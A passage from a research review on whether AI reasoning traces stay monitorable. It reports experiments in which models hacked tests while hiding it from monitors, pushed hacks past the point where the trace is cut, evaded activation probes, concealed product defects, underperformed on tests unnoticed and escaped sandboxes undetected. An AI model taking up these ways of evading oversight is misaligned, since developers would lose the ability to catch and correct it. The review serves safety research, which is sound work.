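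The two parts of the reward are aligned when the same text earns both. A reward for sound steps in a mathematical solution is usually aligned with the reward for a correct answer, since sound steps help the model reach it. The parts are orthogonal when the model can earn one without affecting the other, as with a reward for starting every trace with a heading. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language is nearly orthogonal, although it slightly reduced performance, which suggests a mild conflict.

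Baker's penalty conflicted with the output reward, because the model was rewarded for passing the tests by hacking them but penalised for writing about the hack. To classify a reward correctly, a developer has to know what the output reward actually favours. If nobody has noticed that the tests can be hacked, a penalty for writing about hacking looks harmless.

An improving monitor score can also hide a conflict. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with one visible test and some hidden ones. The reward counted only the visible test, so the model could earn it with code that just returned the answer that test expected. A model can settle on such code immediately, so they penalised early commitment. They cut the trace short, had the model answer several times from that point,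 and reduced the reward if the answers matched its final code.

Across the six training runs with this kind of penalty, the share of outputs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. It varied widely even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Yet every run ended with a median score of zero, which would suggest complete success, because the models had learned to begin with general planning and filler, so that the hack came after the cut. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart only because they had hidden tests, which served the same purpose as the recoloured digits and moved stars did for image classifiers.

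### Rewarding only the output

Leaving the trace out of the reward avoids this conflict but doesn't fully protect the trace. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only the outputs made a model's reasoning less revealing, even on tasks it had not been trained on.

This may already affect commercial models. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so what it learns about writing acceptable answers may carry over to its reasoning. Greenblatt doesn't think the accidental grading is the main cause.

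A faulty reward can produce uninformative traces even when training doesn't pressure the traces to look good. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gave pairs of models the same prompts but different rewards. In one task, the prompt asked for an answer within a word limit. One model was rewarded for staying within the limit and the other for exceeding it. The second model learned to write up to three times too much, while its reasoning was mostly about how to keep the answer short. In another task, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.

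Across the tasks, models trained with a faulty reward hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained with a correct reward. A monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Nobody scored the traces, so training did not reward the models for concealing the hacks. Their reasoning was still about the request they were given, even as training changed their behavior.

The researchers partly repaired this without telling the model what the faulty reward was. They showed another language model some attempts that had earned different rewards, asked it to guess what was being rewarded, and put the best guess into the training prompts. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and in some traces the model openly wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The method works only if a person or program can work out the reward from examples.

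### Choosing between training runs

Developers usually train several versions of a model and release the one that looks best. Redwood Research warns that rejecting versions caught hacking their rewards may favour versions whose hacking is harder to notice.

Suppose that of 100 possible versions, 80 behave well, 15 misbehave and write about it, and five misbehave without writing about it. A developer who rejects every version that the monitor flags is left with 85. Only five of these are bad, compared with 20 of the original 100, so the selection has helped. But the monitor would have caught 15 of the original 20 and catches none of the remaining five, so a clean trace is much weaker evidence than it was before the selection.

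Redwood gives no measurements of this effect's strength. The effect should be weaker than that of training on the monitor's verdict, since a developer chooses between a few versions and training compares millions of outputs. It also depends on what the developer selects for. If the developer rejects versions that have become harder to monitor, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, selection favours traces that let a monitor judge correctly. Rejecting flagged versions instead favours traces with nothing bad in them.

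### Training a trace to be informative

If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to make them more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra training stage to do this. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i and its output oᵢ is

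rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces for the same prompt. Suppose that the model writes four traces and that a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the trace tells a reader nothing about the answer that the prompt doesn't.

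A model could earn this reward by using a private code, like the comma and full stop that could encode the label for Lei's predictor. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's output after a given trace may differ from what the original model would have produced after the same trace. Giving a comma a new meaning would break that limit. They also cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on less informative ones.

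They tested the method on three models whose traces they had first made worse:

- **Shortened reasoning.** Training gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly lowered its monitorability on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale based on Emmons's grades for legibility and coverage. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. On a set of competition maths problems it recovered only 24%.
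- **Training against a monitor.** A small model had learned to hack programming tests in 86% of its attempts, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. Afterwards it hacked in 27% of attempts and the monitor caught 37% of those, with few false alarms. Out of 100 attempts, undetected hacks fell from about 85 to 17.
- **Documents about monitoring.** Training on invented documents had taught a customer-service model to conceal product defects and to avoid writing about it. It denied a defect in 56% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials. Afterwards it denied a defect in 25% of cases, and the monitor caught 93%.

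According to the abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but the first test doesn't support a claim that strong. Still, the results are good evidence that training on traces doesn't always damage them. The method also helped with models whose monitorability nobody had deliberately reduced. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether the answer would be safe.

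Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. In the programming test, the model mostly shifted to traces that already led it to correct code, and only the remaining hacks became easier to see. A developer would welcome this, but it makes it harder to judge how well the method reveals what a model would have done anyway. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that they used artificially damaged models. They don't know whether the gains would persist through later training or appear in stronger agents with naturally arising faults.

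The formula is also limited because it rewards a trace for predicting the output rather than for naming the output's cause. If a passing remark about an airline makes a model choose the other flight every time, that choice is equally likely after every trace. The reward is then zero whether or not the trace mentions the remark, so training doesn't encourage the model to mention it.

### How well models can control their traces

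A model that can control what appears in its reasoning could, in principle, leave out anything incriminating. Researchers call this ability controllability, and in March 2026 it looked reassuringly low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test in which models solve a problem while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome".

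When told to control what they wrote in their reasoning traces, for example by avoiding a word, the best of 13 models obeyed 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. They controlled their final answers much better. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the paper on this research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its traces. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning made control harder. In one small model, training on maths problems cut controllability to less than a tenth of its original level. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that avoiding a word on request is only a stand-in for evading a monitor.

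The reassurance lasted about six months. For traces of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had obeyed 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, obeyed 60.9% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform on a test without being noticed when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

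OpenAI staff attribute the drop to greater intelligence. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary, argues that the drop is too large for that explanation alone. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. OpenAI says that Astra uses little of this and that the effect so far is minimal. Another possible cause is that training data now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. The customer-service experiment shows that such documents can matter.

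OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. In March, more reinforcement learning had appeared to reduce controllability. The effect evidently depends on the model or on what the training rewards.

### Solving problems without writing

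Controllability matters most if a model does not need the text it leaves out. Researchers measure this by forbidding written reasoning and finding the problems that the model can still solve half the time. They express the difficulty of these problems as how long a skilled person would need to solve them.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published new results for mathematics. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

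Other researchers reached a similar but much less certain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of their 37 sets of tasks, so they had to assume that it would fail completely on ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks. Without that assumption, the estimate for the main group of tasks rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours.

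They also ran a test similar to one from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's reasoning with dots gave no benefit. Including the numbers 1 to 500 in the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were unrelated to the problems, so Astra seems to have used the extra text for computation that no reader could follow.

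This weakens the safety argument from necessity, which says that a model cannot do something dangerous without reasoning about it in writing. Some evidence still supports the argument. When OpenAI gave Astra a secret maths task on top of its main one, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that a model may need to write things down for a task without needing to write anything incriminating. Similarly, someone planning a revolution can keep train times in a notebook that the police read, as long as they leave out the plan.

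OpenAI found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when they start from a base model with lower perplexity, meaning one that is better at predicting the next word of ordinary text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. This cause may be hard to avoid, because better prediction is the main purpose of the first stage of training, and developers can't give it up as easily as they can stop grading traces. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to harm monitorability, but it now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

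AISI reaches much the same view from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the team expected. Recent models are better at leaving out material when asked, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

Watching only a model's actions is an incomplete substitute for reading its reasoning. In the least secure of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

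### Reading internal activity instead of the trace

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers can try to read it from the network's internal activity instead. OpenAI is looking into such monitors, according to a passage in its system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing what might come after monitoring written reasoning.

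A tool that translated a model's internal activity into text could show reasoning that the model never writes, including an influence that its trace leaves out. But the translation would still be an explanation, and a fluent one might persuade a reader without being faithful. Access to internal activity also does not guarantee that a monitor works during training. Zhou and Tao tried a probe, a simple program that estimates from internal activity whether a model is hacking. In tests before training, the probe read the activity at the end of the model's code and did better than their other monitors. During training, it read the activity slightly later, after an added question about honesty, where its score was close to zero whatever the model did. All three models trained with it ended up hacking in more than 95% of their outputs. Even a probe that works as intended may stop working during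 training. Zhou and Tao cite experiments by other researchers in which models learned to evade monitors of their internal activity and kept the behaviour that the monitors were meant to detect.

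## Which lessons passed from one research community to the next

In 2019, Pruthi's networks kept using gender even though their attention maps didn't reveal it. Models that learn to evade probes while keeping the behaviour the probes are meant to detect repeat that result in a different setting. The resemblance doesn't show that researchers had forgotten the earlier result, since they may have known of it. Reference lists and author lists are better evidence of what they knew.

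### Five communities

Research on models' reasons comes from at least five communities. They overlap, so each row describes typical work.

| Community | Usual venues | Aim | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | Conferences on user interfaces | Let ordinary users understand and correct a program | Users' understanding and effort, and the corrected model's accuracy |
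| Interpretable machine learning | General AI and data-mining conferences | Find and remove rules that experts reject | Accuracy where the spurious feature no longer helps |
| Language processing | Meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | Learn from fewer labels and, later, explain predictions | Accuracy, match with human highlights, deletion scores |
| Mathematical reasoning | Machine-learning conferences and company papers | Solve harder problems | Share of correct final answers |
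| AI safety | Online forums, company reports and papers | Detect or prevent misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour caught, and false alarms |

How a community measures success affects which problems it notices. Lightman and colleagues judged their reward models by the final answers the models selected. That measure does not depend on whether a written step reflects the network's computation.

Several researchers have worked in more than one of these communities. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both Uesato and colleagues' study of maths problems and Korbak and colleagues' paper on monitoring. Noah Siegel also worked on the maths study and later joined Barez and colleagues in arguing that a chain of thought is not an explanation. Jonathan Uesato and Peter Hase, who had measured how written explanations leak labels, both co-wrote Yanda Chen's 2025 study of hints. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the Barez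 paper and the Korbak paper, which agree that traces are useful for monitoring.

### Who cites whom

Six earlier works are directly relevant to the supervision of reasoning traces: Zaidan's training on highlights, Ross's gradient penalty, DeYoung's ERASER benchmark, Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness, Shrestha's random image regions and Pruthi's deceptive attention. Five papers published between 2017 and 2025 cite them as follows. A dash means the earlier work had not yet appeared or is the citing paper.

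| Citing paper | Zaidan | Ross | DeYoung | Jacovi and Goldberg | Shrestha | Pruthi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues (2017) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uesato and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lightman and colleagues (2023) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lanham and colleagues (2023) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Korbak and colleagues (2025) | No | No | No | No | No | No |

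The link from highlights to gradient penalties is well supported. Ross and colleagues cite Zaidan as an example of how to get annotations from experts, and they cite the later work on images and neural text classifiers. They say the earlier methods either suited only one kind of data or did not fully connect producing explanations with constraining them.

After that, there are almost no citations. The four papers on language models could have cited all six works, but only one of those 24 possible citations exists. It is to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which appeared at the ACL's 2020 meeting along with three of the other works.

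In their papers on step rewards, Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both cite Ought's essay on supervising processes and earlier work on AI systems that tamper with their own feedback. The idea of judging a model's reasoning therefore seems to have reached mathematics mainly from AI safety, not from the research on highlights and heat maps. The explanation research did contribute Ling's algebra problems with written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues cite and Lanham and colleagues used as a test.

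Human-computer interaction had even less visible influence. None of the five lists includes Stumpf's or Kulesza's work on correcting programs through their explanations. Ross and colleagues end by suggesting that people could interactively guide models towards correct explanations. Users of AutoCoder had tried this seven years earlier, with mixed results.

A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of a work. Papers leave out much of what their authors know, and a researcher like Hase brings knowledge from one field to another without citing it. Ideas also spread indirectly. Korbak and colleagues do not cite Jacovi and Goldberg, but they cite Lanham, who does. Similar wording does not prove a connection either. Uesato and colleagues write of reaching "the right answer for the right reason", which is close to the title of Ross's paper but is also an ordinary English phrase.

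### Faithfulness and plausibility: carried forward

Research on language models kept the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, as its citations show. At the start of their paper, Lanham and colleagues quote Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and they use it to question the then-common claim that a model becomes easier to interpret when it reasons step by step. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) also cites Jacovi and Goldberg, and inserts mistakes into chains of thought to test whether the chains are faithful.

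The lesson reached people who study reasoning traces more reliably than people who just use them. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues published a stricter version of their count, which covered 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025. They now separate papers that only describe a chain of thought as an explanation from papers whose central claims fail if the chain is unfaithful, and they put 217 papers in the second group. In 186 of these, the method depended on the chain, for instance because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading it. The other 31 relied on the chain for safety or to justify deployment.

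These figures are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts. The breakdown by field is even rougher because the samples are small. The 40% for medicine, for example, is 14 papers out of 35. But even if the true total were half as large, about a hundred papers would rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against at least four years earlier.

Some safety researchers have since deliberately set faithfulness aside. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that, for most practical purposes, developers don't need to establish that a model's reasoning is faithful, as long as a monitor can detect what it is meant to detect. They point out that a model's actions and a sample of its internal activity also give an incomplete view of the model.

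This is a reasonable change of goal, but plausibility remains a problem because a convincing text can fool a monitor just as it can fool a person. Guan and colleagues report a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which text in a model's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed intended to fool the reward model.

### Testing by intervention: mostly rediscovered

Researchers constantly test reasoning traces by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or adding hints to the prompt. ERASER's deletion scores work in a similar way, but the trace studies credit other work for their methods. Lanham and colleagues present their test with rows of dots as an extension of an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting. Guan and colleagues credit earlier hint experiments and research on bias and fairness, which compares how a model treats matched inputs.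 *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts individual steps, follows Lanham and colleagues.

This deserves little weight, because changing something and observing the result is the basic method of experimental science, and researchers did not need to learn it from ERASER. In 2017, Ross and colleagues already described machine learning as converging on explanations that show how changing an input would change the prediction.

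Researchers who rediscover an idea also meet the same difficulties again. Unfamiliar text can distort DeYoung's deletion scores, and Lanham and colleagues ran into the same problem when their dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text.

The newer tests also address a problem that matters more for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a hint toward option B has no effect on a model, which picks B half the time anyway. If researchers collect 30 responses with the hint and 30 without it, chance alone will produce at least five more Bs with the hint about one time in eight. If they keep only the questions where the hint seemed to work, some of those questions will require the monitor to find an influence that never existed.

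The solution is to choose the questions using one set of responses and score the monitor on another. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for this kind of filtering with most of their datasets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, already uses the released tests and a similar two-stage procedure.

As another control, Guan and colleagues gave their monitor responses from runs with and without the hint, but always told it that the hint was there. A monitor that assumes every hint works will therefore raise false alarms on the runs without one.

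No single intervention detects every kind of unfaithful trace, and Barez and colleagues now match each kind of failure to a test. Changing the prompt can expose a model that argues for an answer it picked because of a hint. If a model makes a mistake and silently corrects it, a careful reader can spot the inconsistency in the text. But when a model takes a shortcut and coherently describes a different method, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59, Barez and colleagues think only access to its internal activity will reveal the shortcut.

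### Random controls: lost on the way to step rewards

Shrestha's experiment with random image regions showed that a method can improve accuracy without using the information in people's annotations. Yessenalina and colleagues had already used a similar control in 2010, when they highlighted random sentences, as had Erion and colleagues in 2019, when they randomised their map of gene interactions. Researchers seem to have thought of this control independently several times without it becoming routine.

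Ross and colleagues did not test random masks, although they knew that penalising every gradient can improve a network by itself. One of their results shows why the control is useful. On their small colour images, they tried penalising the three middle pixels of the top row, and also penalising everything except those pixels. The two masks are exact opposites, yet both let the network reach a given accuracy with fewer examples. This was possible because the images had two valid rules, and each mask discouraged one of them. But someone who saw only the improvement could not have told which mask was right about the top row. (The content of the mask still mattered. Penalising the corners made learning from small datasets harder.)

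Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues, whose studies established step rewards for language models, adopted this idea. Their main texts do not describe a process reward model trained on random or shuffled step labels.

In the closest comparison in the first study, a program labeled each step by comparing its numerical result with known results. When a model trained on these labels selected solutions, 15.9% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on human step labels and 14.8% for one trained only on final answers. The differences are small, but they suggest that training on poor step labels may be no better than training only on final answers.

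Lightman and colleagues had stronger evidence than HINT had before Shrestha tested it, because their small reward models did better when the labels located the first mistake than when the labels only showed that a solution contained one. A further test would be a random control that moves each "first mistake" label to a random step. If a reward model trained on those labels did equally well, the benefit would come from labels that vary within a solution, and people would not need to find the real mistakes.

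That outcome is unlikely if the test is finding mistakes. A model trained on Lightman's labels did fairly well at locating the first error in ProcessBench, a skill random labels could hardly teach. The outcome is more plausible if the test is choosing between finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues measured success. In Zhang's comparison, the source of the step labels greatly affected how well models found mistakes but barely affected how well they chose answers. If label quality has so little effect on choosing answers, random labels might not make much difference either.

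The same gap remains in some work on images, such as Gong's 2026 experiments with human-drawn boxes.

### Keeping the audit signal out of training: rediscovered

Safety researchers' view of step rewards changed quickly. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, including Bowen Baker, called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people approve of. Two years later, after leading the experiment in which a model kept hacking its tests but stopped writing about it, Baker advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning traces.

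The two positions are compatible up to a point, because rewarding correct algebra gives a model little reason to hide anything, while penalising it for admitting to a hack gives it a reason to hide the hack. But the earlier paper did not warn that rewarding a trace could make it less useful for detecting bad behaviour, and it does not cite Pruthi's work, which might have prompted such a warning.

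AI safety researchers had their own reasons to be wary. Lanham had suggested in 2022 that training on people's approval of the reasoning might teach a model to disguise it. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written reasoning may not represent a model's internal reasoning, particularly where deception is possible. These warnings came from thinking about how AI systems might exploit their rewards, and there is no sign in the citations that they drew on the attention experiments. The lesson therefore seems to have been rediscovered, though the new experiments also added something, since Baker's team was trying to stop reward hacking, whereas Pruthi had set out to deceive people.

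The lesson spread within months after Baker's results came out. Korbak and colleagues cite those results when they list direct supervision of traces among the threats to monitoring, and give the Uesato and Lightman studies as examples of such supervision.

It is less clear that developers changed their practice because of the lesson. An online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper suggests that process supervision became less common simply because rewarding outcomes worked better. Developers who had already stopped grading steps gave up little by following the advice against grading traces. That advice will be harder to follow if grading traces becomes worthwhile again.

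This lesson has also proved harder to follow than to accept. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI did not directly reward the style or content of traces during reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that this boundary was "porous" and that one of OpenAI's methods for teaching models its safety rules includes one round of training that selects traces by their content. The following year, OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen some models' traces after all.

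Damage from such pressure may also be narrow enough to miss. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained two models to write less informative traces. They rewarded the first for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. It began to write far less, eventually reducing some traces to a single filler word, such as "Weasel", and their tests easily detected the change. They penalised the second for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly on just one of the 13 tests, probably because the topics seldom came up in training.

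### Do lessons about heat maps apply to reasoning?

One reply is that a chain of thought differs in kind from a saliency map. A program draws the map after the network has produced its answer, so deleting the map doesn't change the answer. A language model reads its own chain of thought and may need it to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory.

Because a reasoning trace feeds into the answer, researchers can edit the explanation itself and see whether the answer changes, while with a saliency map they can only edit the input or the network. Rewarding better steps can also change how a model solves a problem, as it did in the maths experiments. A trace can also be useful without being complete, as Zaman and Srivastava argued against the first version of the Barez paper. The revised version cites their caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness,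 and now describes a trace that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false".

However, reasoning traces should be compared with the older explanations that were also part of the computation, not with saliency maps. Those explanations did not stay informative just because the network used them. Attention weights directly multiply the vectors that produce a prediction, yet Pruthi's networks kept using gender after training had removed it from the attention weights. The words chosen by Lei's selector are even closer to a reasoning trace, since the predictor sees nothing else, but a comma could come to mean "negative".

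A case that Barez and colleagues take from Jack Lindsey and colleagues shows the same problem in a language model. The prompt gave the model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used 0.8 as the value of a cosine and arrived at 4. Its internal activity showed that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. Changing the 0.8 might well change the answer, so the step could pass an intervention test and still be a rationalisation.

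The stronger argument for traces has two parts. First, Korbak and colleagues point out that language models learn from enormous amounts of human text before they learn to reason, so they tend to use words in their ordinary senses. Lei's networks had no such tendency and could use a comma to encode anything. Second, a language model cannot move a long calculation out of its trace if it must write down the steps to finish it, whereas Pruthi's networks could easily move information about gender to a neighbouring word.

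The old warning about training on the audit signal should therefore apply fully to easy tasks, where the trace is optional, and less to tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning. Even on those tasks, the model may write down the steps it needs but leave out its motive. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics also suggest that fewer tasks now require written reasoning.
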